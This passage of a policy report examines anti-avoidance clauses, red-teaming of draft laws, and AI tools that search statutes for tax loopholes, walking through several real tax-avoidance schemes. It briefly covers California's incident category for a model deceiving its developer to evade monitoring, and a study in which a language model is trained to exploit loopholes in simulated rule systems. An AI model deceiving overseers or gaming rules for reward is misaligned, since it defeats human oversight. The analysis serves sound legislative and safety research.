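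Advance rulings are practical for frontier models because so few companies train them. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar procedure, which lets a company ask the science ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact". The clause sets a two-year limit because models change quickly. Under the French tax procedure, silence from the tax authority protects the taxpayer completely. The clause departs from this because an overworked regulator should not be able to exempt a dangerous model by missing a deadline. Paragraph 6 also excludes hypothetical questions, so that a firm cannot submit one variant after another to find the limit of what is allowed.

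### Three arrangements tested

The table applies the clause to a statute with a 10^26-operation threshold, and to a hiring law like New York City's.

| Arrangement | Is avoidance a main purpose? | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 6 × 10^25 | Yes, if the sister company has no other role | Yes |
| Two rival laboratories share the same training run to split its cost | Open to dispute | Unclear |
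| An unrelated company continues training from openly published weights | No | No |
| An employer adds a reviewer, on legal advice, who approves nearly every score | Yes | Yes |
| An employer sincerely relies on a reviewer who defers to the tool | No | No |
| A small firm distils a powerful model through paid access | No | No |

The sister company is the easy case, and the one the legislature could most easily settle without a general clause. A definition that adds up connected training runs would cover it without an inquiry into motives. The general clause is more useful for the naming power in paragraph 4, because without it each company could claim that the other owed the report.

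For the rival laboratories, the result depends on evidence such as internal emails and the terms of the contract. Sharing an expensive training run is a good commercial reason, but if lawyers fixed the handover point to keep each side below the threshold, avoidance was probably a main purpose too. An advance ruling would help most here, since both companies could find out how the clause would apply to them before spending the money.

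Yew and colleagues describe another way to spread training that the clause would miss. If a developer trains a model across many scattered devices, nobody may be able to count the operations reliably, and the developer can say it did not know it had crossed the threshold. The regulator then cannot show that a duty would have applied. The law would handle this better by presuming that the developer is over the threshold unless its records show otherwise.

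The reviewer cases show the main weakness of a purpose test. Suppose recruiters have 20 seconds for each applicant and follow the tool's score 99 times out of 100. Their review serves almost no function, so if the employer added it to escape the audit, the clause covers the tool. Another employer may add the same step because it honestly believes in human judgement. Its applicants face the same risk of a biased score, but the clause does not apply. People often defer to machines without any plan to avoid a law, so the second kind of employer is probably more common. A test of effect, like Article 13(4) of the DMA, would cover both cases, as would a broad definition like the one in Colorado's abandoned 2024 act. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidelines already cover both.

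Distillation by a third party does not meet the first step. Without distilling, the small firm would probably have no powerful model at all, so it has not escaped a duty it would otherwise owe. Even if the large developer pays the small firm to make the student model and then buys it back, the developer avoids no duty under the current state laws, since it could distil the model itself without the laws covering it. New York's legislature also deleted its distillation clause in 2026, and under paragraph 3 a court would have to weigh that as a sign that the legislature meant to leave distilled models out.

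The answer would change if New York had kept the clause covering models that developers distil from their own. The buy-back would then be an obvious way to avoid a real duty, and the general clause would stop it. A general clause protects the duties a legislature has created, so it is more useful in a statute whose specific rules are already good.

### Vagueness and fair notice

The American objection to such a clause is constitutional. Under Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". A developer could argue that the phrase "defeats the purpose" is too vague to meet this standard.

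The Supreme Court is more tolerant of vague business regulation. In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), it upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. The Court reasoned that businesses can study the law before they act and may be able to ask the authorities what it means, that civil penalties are less serious than criminal ones, and that a requirement of intent makes a law less vague. The sample clause has a purpose test, civil consequences and a procedure for rulings, so it should do reasonably well by those standards. A version with criminal penalties would be much more likely to be struck down.

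Hoffman Estates also calls for a stricter test where a law threatens protected speech. Developers would ask for that test because the state compels the speech in safety reports. The state could answer that the free-speech question comes from the underlying duty to publish, and that the clause only decides who has that duty, but no court has ruled on that argument.

The date in paragraph 4 addresses a different complaint, lack of notice. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had not told them, before the broadcasts, that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules. A regulator that covers a model only from the date of its warning avoids that mistake. Paragraph 5 is still open to this objection because it allows penalties for earlier conduct, and a cautious American drafter might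 leave it out. Doing so would lose some deterrence against schemes that the regulator discovers late.

### Research and weak regulators

A vague clause could also discourage useful work. Universities that pool computers for a training run might worry that a regulator would treat this as a scheme to stay below a threshold. The risk is small for frontier laws, because if a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million, and few academic groups can spend close to that. But the EU's high-risk rules affect thousands of small firms that cannot afford to argue with regulators about their purposes, so a legislature might reasonably limit the clause to frontier developers at first.

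Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes sometimes produce socially beneficial innovation. A developer that learns to train a good model with a tenth of the computing power, partly to stay under a threshold, also saves a great deal of electricity. Paragraph 2 does not apply to that developer. A legislature worried about the abilities of efficient models should change the trigger, because a developer that openly uses less computing power is not abusing anything.

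Weak regulators are a harder problem, because a general clause requires staff who can read training records, reconstruct a company's motives and defend their reasoning in court. In California the attorney general enforces SB 53 and no agency gives rulings on it, so paragraph 6 would need a new office. The Commission has far more experience of such disputes, yet its dealings with Apple still took more than a year after the fine. In *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, the campaign group EDRi alleges "deliberate circumvention by almost all gatekeepers".

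A weak regulator could misuse the clause as well as neglect it. It could grant generous rulings to companies that it depends on for information, or threaten a company that has fallen out of political favour. Requiring it to publish its reasons would make both harder. An independent panel like Britain's would also help, provided the regulator does not appoint its members. But if a state cannot pay for a competent office, precise definitions are probably the better choice, since an ordinary prosecutor can enforce them.

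### From principles to rules

Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), recommended that policymakers first require frontier developers to follow high-level principles, such as making systems safe and secure, while regulators closely monitor compliance and urgently build their own capacity. Detailed rules written too early go out of date and encourage box-ticking, but requirements should probably become more specific as practice matures. This argument rests on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

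Their proposal concerns what developers must do, whereas an anti-avoidance clause concerns who must do it. The American states have already chosen precise numbers to decide who is covered, so in their laws a general clause would come after the rules. The reasoning still applies to new arrangements. A regulator could decide the first few cases of shared training under the clause, and the legislature could then write a definition based on those cases. Kaplow's analysis of costs supports this approach if such cases keep coming up.

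McBarnet's evidence suggests keeping the clause after the rule exists, since companies will search the new wording for gaps as they did the old. The sequence's weak point is its assumption that regulators will build their capacity in the meantime. If they do not, developers will spend several years under principles that nobody enforces, and only they will have enough experience to write the rules.

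Article 12 of the DMA gives the Commission a formal way to turn cases into rules. The Commission can adopt a delegated act that specifies how gatekeepers must perform a duty or extends the duty to other services. It must first carry out a market investigation and publish the findings within 18 months. That is quick for European legislation but slow for AI. The drafter of an AI statute would want a deadline of perhaps six months, with the general clause covering new cases in the meantime.

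## Adversarial review of a bill before enactment

A general clause helps a regulator deal with schemes that firms have already devised. Drafters can also look for schemes themselves while a bill is still easy to change. The best-documented stress test of this kind was of the 2017 American tax bill. Varian and Liberty Global later used gaps in the resulting act.

### The tax bill of 2017

The Senate published its version of the bill on 9 November 2017, the same day the House version left committee. David Kamin, a law professor at New York University who had worked on tax policy in the Obama White House, realised that Congress would skip most of the usual hearings. He asked tax scholars around the country "to drop everything", according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. Twelve professors and one practising lawyer posted their findings on 7 December.

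Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues (2017), in *The Games They Will Play*, divided the problems into games (ways for taxpayers to exploit the rules), roadblocks (conflicts with other law, such as trade agreements) and glitches (drafting mistakes). They described each game as a taxpayer would carry it out, and usually suggested a fix. Much of the material came from blog posts, a tweet and a forthcoming article by the tax lawyer Michael Schler, so they were largely collecting what specialists had already noticed. They did not rank the games or estimate what each would cost.

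Both chambers had passed their bills by the time the report appeared. A conference committee released the merged text on Friday 15 December. The team analysed it over the weekend and posted an update on Monday. Congress passed the bill within two days.

### Five predictions and their results

The act capped a person's federal deduction for state and local taxes at $10,000 a year. Officials expected the cap to raise more than $500 billion over ten years. The team predicted that states would replace taxes that were no longer deductible with payments that still were.

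One method was for a state to accept charitable gifts to a public fund and cancel most of the donor's state tax in return. A donor in the 24% federal bracket who gave $100 and received a 90% state credit would save $90 in state tax and $24 in federal tax, a profit of $14. New York enacted an 85% credit, but a federal regulation ended this method in 2019.

Another method relied on "pass-through" businesses, such as partnerships, whose owners pay federal income tax on the profits. Suppose a partner earns $1 million and owes $100,000 in state income tax, but cannot deduct any of it because her property tax has already used up the $10,000 cap. If the state taxes the partnership instead and gives her a matching credit, the partnership deducts the tax before the profit reaches her. She saves $37,000 in federal tax at the top rate, and the state still collects the same amount. The IRS accepted this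 in 2020, and 36 of the 41 states where it is possible have adopted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SALT Cap* (2025). The prediction was right, although regulators blocked one of the methods.

**Cost of goods sold.** The act created a minimum tax, known as BEAT, on large multinationals that reduce their American profits through deductible payments to foreign affiliates. The cost of goods sold is not technically a deduction, because a company subtracts it before calculating its income. In their update of 18 December, Avi-Yonah and colleagues pointed out that a foreign affiliate could therefore stop charging the American company a royalty for intellectual property and instead sell it a product that incorporates the property. Six months later, PwC's *Taxpayers may be able to reduce BEAT liability* (2018) advised clients that they might pay less by increasing their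 cost of goods sold.

Laplante, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Just BEAT it*, tested whether companies relabelled costs to avoid BEAT, which applies to groups with at least $500 million in revenue. They compared the sales of foreign subsidiaries in groups subject to the tax with sales in groups that were not, taking account of where the parent company was. Sales rose in the groups subject to the tax, and rose most in those that made more payments to affiliates. This is good but indirect evidence of relabelling, which the researchers inferred from sales.

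**Employees who become contractors.** The act gave owners of pass-through businesses a 20% deduction that employees could not claim. The team expected many well-paid employees to become contractors or partners. In *How Do Business Owners Respond to a Tax Cut?*, Goodman, Lim and colleagues found no evidence of a move from employee to contractor status in 2018 and 2019, but they did find that partnerships cut owner pay that did not qualify for the deduction by about 10% to 15%. So the prediction was mostly wrong, at least for the first two years. A partnership can easily reclassify what it pays an existing partner, whereas an employee who becomes a contractor may lose benefits and job security.

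**Cracking.** The highest-paid lawyers and doctors could not claim the deduction on their professional income. The team predicted that they would "crack" their firms apart, for example by moving the office building into a separate company that charged the firm a high rent, because rent could qualify. Advisers took up the word, and the Treasury responded in August 2018 by proposing to treat such a company as part of the firm if the same people owned at least half of both. Kamin, Gamage and colleagues (2019), in *The Games They Will Play*, the journal version of the report, noted that firms could still crack by splitting off a business that sells to outside customers or by letting different people own the support company. The prediction was at least partly right, but there is no count of how many firms cracked.

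The act taxed some export income at a reduced rate. The team thought this broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and that the United States would most likely drop the lower rate under threat of sanctions. The WTO has not ruled on the matter, and in 2025 Congress kept a reduced rate in revised form. A challenge was probably less worthwhile because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019.

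The Center for Public Integrity noted that the professors also failed to anticipate that some countries would begin taxing the profits American companies tried to bring home. These taxes discouraged the transfers that Congress wanted.

### What Congress did with the warnings

The conference committee's text shows a mixed response to the first report.

| Warning of 7 December | Conference bill of 15 December |
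|---|---|
| States could shift from income tax to property tax, the only kind still deductible | Closed, because the cap now covered both |
| Companies could borrow to buy foreign factories and so shield other income from a new minimum tax | Largely closed |
| Employees could become partners to get the pass-through deduction | Narrowed, because the income limit for professional couples fell from $500,000 to $315,000 |
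| A business could qualify by paying token wages | Loosened, because owning buildings or equipment now also counted |
| States could use charitable gifts, payroll taxes or taxes on businesses | Left open |
| Exporters could sell goods abroad at the low rate and have them resold in America | Left open |

The committee may have made the helpful changes independently of the team's work, since many people were criticising the bill. The Center for Public Integrity found no signs that anyone in Congress had read the update. The Treasury paid more attention, and some of its 2018 rules addressed schemes on the team's list.

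Mistakes were harder to fix after enactment. One late provision gave farmers a large tax break if they sold their grain to cooperatives, and independent grain dealers protested that it would ruin them. Congress corrected the mistake in March 2018, but the opposition won more tax relief for low-income housing in return. House Republicans later drafted a bill to fix about half a dozen other problems, but it never reached a vote.

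### Standing checks in Europe

Kamin's team was improvised, but some governments have permanent procedures for reviewing bills. The Dutch tax administration carries out an "implementation test" on tax bills, and the government publishes the test with the bill. Officials assess whether their computer systems can handle the change in time, whether inspectors can enforce the rule, whether it is open to fraud and how much complexity it adds. The test requires a nearly final text and staff who know the systems.

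In 2013 it emerged that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses, claimed advance payments of benefits and disappeared before anyone checked. Stricter enforcement afterwards contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. In 2021 a parliamentary committee on implementing agencies concluded that ministries and parliament had paid too little attention to whether agencies could carry out the laws they were given. Testing a bill for fraud resistance is of little use if politicians ignore the results, and testing only for fraud can lead to rules that hurt honest people.

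"Crime proofing" examines whether a draft law would create opportunities for crime. Transcrime, an Italian research centre, developed a method for EU legislation in the mid-2000s. An analyst first screens the proposal for features that tend to attract offenders, such as a new subsidy, a ban on a popular product or a higher cost for a legal activity. For example, a rule that makes legal waste disposal more expensive also makes illegal dumping more profitable. If the proposal has any of these features, the analyst works out who could exploit them and how, and suggests changes. The method did not become a routine step in EU lawmaking. It targets evasion, but the same screening questions would work for avoidance.

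In a German simulation game, or *Planspiel*, officials apply a draft law to real cases before parliament votes. The German Institute of Urban Affairs has run several on amendments to the federal building code. Planners from towns of different sizes apply the draft to sites they know and report where the wording fails or creates needless work. The game takes a few months and requires towns willing to take part. It is good at finding rules that do not work but less likely to find loopholes, because the players want the law to succeed.

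Nobody seems to have measured how many avoidance schemes any of these procedures prevented. The evidence for them is mostly that the people involved found them useful.

### Red-teaming AI bills

In computer security, a red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former US Federal Trade Commission official, applied this method to California's SB 1047 in 2024, a few weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, a post in his newsletter Out of Control, lists several people who might abuse the bill, including a disgruntled employee, a competitor and an auditor who wants to please a client while obeying the letter of the law. It then works through two others, an ambitious prosecutor and an official who wants to stop AI development.

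In the prosecutor's case, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that it had checked with a tool built on a large AI model, and millions of computers stop working. The damage is $400 million, below the bill's $500 million threshold. But the bill also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", so the prosecutor uses that phrase to pursue the model's developer, which has the most money. She then argues that the accident itself shows the developer took too little care. Chilson thought many developers would settle, even with a good defence.

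An official could stretch the bill even if no accident had occurred. The bill required developers to send the state their safety protocols. An agency could investigate each protocol, demand more information and perhaps ask a court to halt development in the meantime. This would turn a duty to send a document into something close to a licensing requirement.

Chilson opposed the bill, and his scenarios concern overzealous enforcers more than firms that avoid the law. Nobody can test them against actual enforcement, because the bill never took effect. They still usefully complement a search for loopholes, because the two kinds of reviewer would disagree about the same words. Someone looking for loopholes would keep the phrase about comparable severity, because it stops a developer from arguing that damage of $490 million does not count. Chilson's prosecutor scenario illustrates how the phrase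 makes the law less certain. SB 53, the bill's successor, omits the phrase and sets its threshold at $1 billion.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), treats laws like computer code. A loophole is a vulnerability, a scheme that uses it is an exploit and an amendment is a patch. He proposes that legislatures let red teams attack a bill before it passes, as software companies do with their products. Early testing matters more for laws because they are harder to fix. A software company can often patch a flaw within days, but Congress needed about three months and a political concession to correct the grain mistake. People who benefit from a flaw in a law can also lobby against fixing it.

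### A procedure for drafters

A legislature could combine these approaches in six steps:

1. **State the purpose.** The sponsor writes one sentence for each duty, saying what it should achieve. Without this, reviewers cannot tell a loophole from a policy choice.
2. **Assign adversaries.** Each reviewer plays a specific person with a goal and a budget, such as a general counsel with $2 million and three months. At least one plays an abusive enforcer.
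3. **Collect schemes.** Reviewers describe each scheme on one page, with the steps, the words it relies on, its cost and what the public would lose. Two teams work separately.
4. **Rank them.** A scheme matters if it pays for the firm, allowing for the chance that it fails. Among those that pay, the most urgent are the ones that many firms would use or that would do the most harm.
5. **Redraft.** Drafters fix the worst schemes, then apply the new text to ordinary cases, as in the German games, to see whether it burdens honest firms.
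6. **Repeat.** New reviewers attack the new text.

The two teams also help a legislature to decide when to stop. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds $n_1$ schemes, the other finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

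If the teams find 12 and 10 schemes, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16 different schemes, so about four remain unfound. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

### The procedure applied to incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of "discovering" it. The term covers four kinds of event:

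- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

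If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has to tell an authority within 24 hours. In the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, the 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

The purpose could be: "The state should learn of any event suggesting that a frontier model may soon cause serious harm, while there is still time to act." The first adversary is a lawyer at a large developer that is raising money. She has $2 million and wants no report to reach the state for three months. The second is an engineering manager with no budget who simply wants less paperwork. The third is Chilson's prosecutor. The first two might suggest these schemes against the Californian text, in order of priority:

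| Scheme | Cost to the developer | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|
| Report a theft of weights only if somebody gets hurt | None | Any warning before the thief uses the model |
| Let only a monthly committee classify incidents, and count the 15 days from its decision | Very low | Up to a month |
| Hire a contractor to monitor the models and report every quarter | Low | Up to three months |
| Describe most internal use as a test designed to elicit deception | Low, but hard to defend | Most reports of deceptive models |
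| Keep no logs | High, because engineers need them | Nearly everything |

The first scheme ranks highest because it requires no planning. A developer whose weights have been stolen complies with the definition even if it reports nothing until someone is injured. The 24-hour rule does not help, since it applies only to events that count as incidents. New York's 2025 text defined incidents more broadly, including the theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

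The committee scheme could well fail in court, because a judge may decide that a company has discovered an incident once its employees know about it. But California's maximum fine of $1 million is within the lawyer's budget, so the scheme might still be worth trying. Suppose a model escapes its controls and someone is hurt. An engineer sees the evidence on day 2, but the committee doesn't classify the event until day 30. By the developer's reading, the report is due on day 45, whereas New York's 2025 wording would have made it due on day 5.

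Other laws have already dealt with this problem. American health-privacy rules treat a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day that any employee or agent knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days from when they decide that a cyberattack is material, but requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay". The health rule is harder to avoid because it does not wait for a decision. A first redraft might borrow from it:

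1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
2. The 15 days begin when any employee, contractor or agent of the developer first knows, or with reasonable diligence would have known, facts that give reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred.
3. A test counts as designed to elicit deception only if the developer recorded that aim before the test began.

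In the example, the report would now be due on day 17. The contractor scheme fails too, because the 15 days start when the contractor knows. The phrase "reasonable diligence" also deters a developer from choosing not to keep logs.

In the second round, the prosecutor points out that an employee who opens a weights file without the right permission would trigger paragraph 1. The drafters could limit the paragraph to copying weights to a place the developer does not control, which would still cover theft by an insider. The lawyer next suggests reporting every minor alert so that the state overlooks the serious one. Requiring a severity rating for each incident, signed by a senior manager, would make that riskier. She also notices that a small model distilled from a frontier model is not a frontier model, so its theft never counts. No change to the reporting clause can fix that, so the finding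 goes to whoever is drafting the main definition.

### Deliberate loopholes

A stress test assumes that legislators want to close the gaps it finds. The pass-through workaround shows how hard it can be to tell whether they do. The S Corporation Association, which lobbies for pass-through businesses, calls the workaround "the law as it was intended". A footnote in the conference committee's report, quoted by Kamin and colleagues, gives this some support, because it stated that taxes on a business would still reduce its owners' taxable income. But the footnote does not show that Congress expected states to create such taxes just to defeat the cap.

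By 2025, Congress certainly knew about the workaround to the cap on state and local tax (SALT) deductions. Walczak explains in *Senate Softens Blow for Pass-Throughs Using Current SALT Workarounds* that the House's tax bill would have denied it to lawyers, accountants, doctors and some other professionals. The Senate restored it at a cost of $37 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate restores key SALT cap workaround for service businesses*. The House's partial repeal would have raised $73 billion over ten years, according to official estimates in Bloomberg Government's *GOP's Big, Beautiful Bill Poses Disadvantages to High-Tax States* (2025). The final law raised the cap to $40,000 and left the workaround in place. The research group ITEP has urged Congress to count the state taxes used in the workaround towards the new cap.

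Reviewers can make legislators admit to a gap that a majority wants, even if reviewers cannot close it. The sponsor could be required to mark each finding as intended or unintended, in writing, before the final vote. The bill could then state any intended gap as an open exemption, which smaller firms without expensive lawyers could use too. The written answers would also help courts, because without them a firm could argue that the legislature read the warning, did nothing and therefore accepted the scheme, much as Justice Côté reasoned about foreseeable gaps in Deans Knight.

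### Conflicts, deadlines and publicity

The people best at finding loopholes often earn their living from them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reported that dozens of Republican staff members, many of whom had helped write the 2017 act, were leaving for law and accounting firms. A reviewer who expects to advise AI developers next year has a reason to withhold the best scheme. Funding can also raise doubts. Transcrime, which has applied crime proofing to tobacco rules, took money from Philip Morris International for research on the illicit tobacco trade. Disclosure and a ban on advising affected firms for a year or two would help, but might deter the best candidates. Paying reviewers for each scheme that the drafters accept would give them a reason to reveal what they know, and a second team might find what the first concealed.

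Time is the most common obstacle. The 2017 bill became law 43 days after the Senate published its first version. AI bills can also change late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 53 six days after the latest amendments, according to its briefing for legislators (*SB 53*, 2025). Kamin's team spent four weeks on its first report but only a weekend on the update, because it already knew the bill. A legislature could therefore start the review when a bill is introduced and have the same people check only the late changes. A rule against voting within, say, ten days of the final text would protect time for that check, though a majority in a hurry can usually suspend its own rules.

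Publishing the findings may also help avoiders. PwC's advice about BEAT came out six months after the team had described the same gap. Tax advisers would almost certainly have noticed the gap anyway, because the difference between a deduction and the cost of goods sold is basic accounting. Publication probably sped up the scheme at most. The Treasury also learned from the list. Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the software company first and publishing after a deadline, often 90 days. Reviewers of a bill could report each scheme to the drafters in private, then publish any unfixed ones a week before the final vote. Legislators would then know what they were voting for, and firms would gain only a few days' head start.

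## Searching draft laws for loopholes with AI

Kamin's team of thirteen had one weekend to check the final text of the 2017 tax bill, and even a year would not have been enough to compare it with the rest of American tax law. Researchers have tried two ways to automate the search for loopholes. Some translate the law into code and simulate what taxpayers could do under it. Others give the text to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

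### Translating the law into code

Software companies already search their own products for faults in this way. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the Yale legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2026) cites Microsoft, which used a "model checker" to find faulty drivers before they crashed customers' computers. A model checker works through the situations a program could get into and looks for any that break a rule.

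Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that explores tax plans. They wrote provisions from a dozen legal sources as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The simulated taxpayer is an American company that owns a patent and wants to do business in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. It can set up subsidiaries, license the patent within the group at 90% of the licensee's revenue, and transfer the patent once. The search works as follows:

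1. The program tries thousands of sequences of these moves. It favours short plans at first and profitable ones later.
2. It works out the tax on each plan, applying the largest reduction that the rules allow.
3. It keeps the plans that earn revenue in all four countries and ranks them by profit after tax.
4. It looks for sudden drops in the ranking and compares the provisions that plans on either side relied on.

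The plans in the ranking are economically equivalent, so their profits should be nearly the same under a tax law without loopholes, but profits fell in steps. Plans in the most profitable group used two Dutch provisions about three times each, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program searched for the structure that the profitable plans shared and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the corporate group. This structure is the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

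The researchers already knew this scheme and chose the provisions that make it possible. Their result shows that a program can assemble a known scheme from its parts, which is much easier than finding an unknown one in a whole tax code. The main obstacle is translating law into code. Fratrič and colleagues asked language models to turn plain descriptions of legal conditions into code and concluded that even the larger models did not do it well enough. Ambiguous wording is less of a problem than one might expect, because a user can enter two readings of a provision as separate rules and see which one allows a scheme.

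The method would suit the numerical triggers in AI laws. The program would add up duties instead of taxes, and the moves would be training a model, modifying it, distilling it and setting up an affiliate. For example, a developer that sells a frontier model in California has a reporting duty that it would not have if it sold only a model distilled from it. If customers get much the same product either way, the difference in duties would show up as the difference in tax did. Phrases such as "materially influence" would be much harder to code.

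### Giving a model the text

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022), in *Shelter Check*, proposed software that would work from the raw text of statutes, regulations, rulings and cases, try combinations of old and new law, and report any that saved tax. Congressional staff would run a tax bill through it before a vote, and a judge's clerk could do the same with a draft opinion. Blair-Stanek and coauthors counted about 1.7 million words in the US tax code, 11 million in the Treasury regulations and more than 50,000 decided cases, which is more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

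One of their examples shows why drafters should check even rules that look harsh. In 1974 the IRS ruled that when a company pays for another company's shares with its own, it has a "basis" of zero in the shares it receives. Basis is roughly what a taxpayer counts as having paid for an asset, and a low basis normally means more tax on a sale. But a separate provision taxed American companies on their foreign subsidiaries' investments in American property, and it measured the taxable amount by basis. The accountancy firm PwC designed a scheme in which the foreign subsidiary exchanged cash and its own shares for shares in a new American company. PwC claimed that the new company's shares had a basis of zero, so the group could bring the cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006. A program that compared the draft ruling with existing law might have found this loophole in 1974.

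Checking a draft is also much less work than searching all existing law. If there are 100,000 legal authorities and a scheme combines two of them, checking a new authority requires 100,000 comparisons, while searching existing law requires about five billion.

Two measures describe how well such a tool works. Recall is the share of the real loopholes that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real:

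$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real loopholes found}}{\text{all real loopholes}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real loopholes found}}{\text{all reports}}$$

If a bill has 10 loopholes and a tool reports 20, of which eight are real, the tool's recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Blair-Stanek and colleagues argued that recall matters more, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting bad ideas but poor at foreseeing new ones. Their argument holds as long as the lawyers have time to read all the reports.

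### Thirty-six known tax strategies

Three years later, the same researchers tested how much language models had improved. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), they wrote up 36 real tax strategies, each with the legal texts, the taxpayer's situation, the goals and the steps. Most came from the IRS's published list of avoidance schemes, and two exploited flaws in the 2017 tax act. Each of the 36 took a specialist at least nine hours to prepare, and such specialists often charge over $1,000 an hour.

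They also made a broken copy of each strategy by changing one step. In one strategy, an American taxpayer uses trusts to claim a loss of $80 on a foreigner's asset. The strategy works only if the American alone has the power to take the trust's property, and in the broken copy the foreigner has that power instead. The researchers then asked each model whether the strategy was "viable", which roughly means arguable enough to avoid penalties. The table shows how often the models answered yes without expert analysis. The last column is calculated from those results, assuming that only one in ten of the ideas a tool considers works.

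| Model | Working strategies called viable | Broken strategies called viable | Precision if one idea in ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11% |

Llama, an older type of model that does not reason at length before answering, accepted almost every strategy. The other three recognised nearly every working strategy but also accepted between a third and more than half of the broken ones. Given 1,000 ideas, o3 would report about 400, of which about 97 would be real. At an assumed two hours per report, a lawyer would need about 800 hours to check them.

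The researchers also asked whether each strategy was "correct", meaning that it would hold up in court. The three reasoning models accepted none of the broken strategies, but this is little evidence of the models' skill, because the researchers had reworded the broken steps until the models stopped accepting them.

Models were worse at inventing strategies than at judging them. When the researchers blanked out one step, the best models restored it exactly in slightly more than half of 144 attempts. The researchers also asked two earlier models to write whole strategies from the legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goals. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies fully worked, as did 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36. Models were poor substitutes for the expert in this grading. On a scale of agreement where 1 means two graders rank the strategies identically, o3 and Gemini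 scored 0.48 with the expert and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30.

### A strategy from o1-preview

One of o1-preview's 11 successes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank invests for several participants, and a straddle, a pair of financial bets of which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and the straddle has moved by $100:

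1. The fund sells the losing bet, so $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other participants pay in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 10%.
3. Later in the same tax year, but in a new accounting period, the fund sells the winning bet. Only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer reports a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing. Congress restricted straddles to stop people from taking the loss in one year and the gain in a later one, but here the fund sells both bets in the same year. The other participants report $90 of gain, so presumably they would have to pay little or no tax.

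The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version of the strategy. The expert had given it top marks, meaning it worked under the legal texts in the prompt. But in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the researchers called it "probably a loser in court" and thought that users would probably have to report it to the IRS. Both verdicts can be right because a court can also apply doctrines that were not in the prompt. The obvious one is economic substance, since the strategy hardly changes the taxpayer's real position.

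A model given only the text of a statute will therefore overestimate how many tax schemes would succeed. The error is probably smaller for AI laws, because courts have not developed a comparable anti-avoidance doctrine for them.

### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked their models for tax strategies. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether a model would find loopholes when nobody had told it to look. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program scores a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. They built 72 simulated rule systems of three types:

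- 32 historical systems, which reconstruct real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes, such as the rules on share trading by company insiders, airline ticket conditions and basketball's salary cap;
- 20 synthetic systems, which are invented but realistic and contain planted loopholes of common types, such as registering several companies to collect a benefit several times;
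- 20 fictional systems, which move the synthetic rules and loopholes to imaginary worlds, such as an academy of magic.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, whose weights anyone can download. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, ran the simulation. Each round went like this:

1. Qwen receives the rules, its role and the scoring system, with an instruction to score as high as possible. It writes six plans.
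2. Gemini matches each plan to a hidden list of possible actions, works out the consequences from fixed rules and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks the current rules earns no reward. A permitted plan earns more if it ranks high among the six, and more again if it beats the best score so far.
4. Training adjusts Qwen towards the plans with higher rewards.
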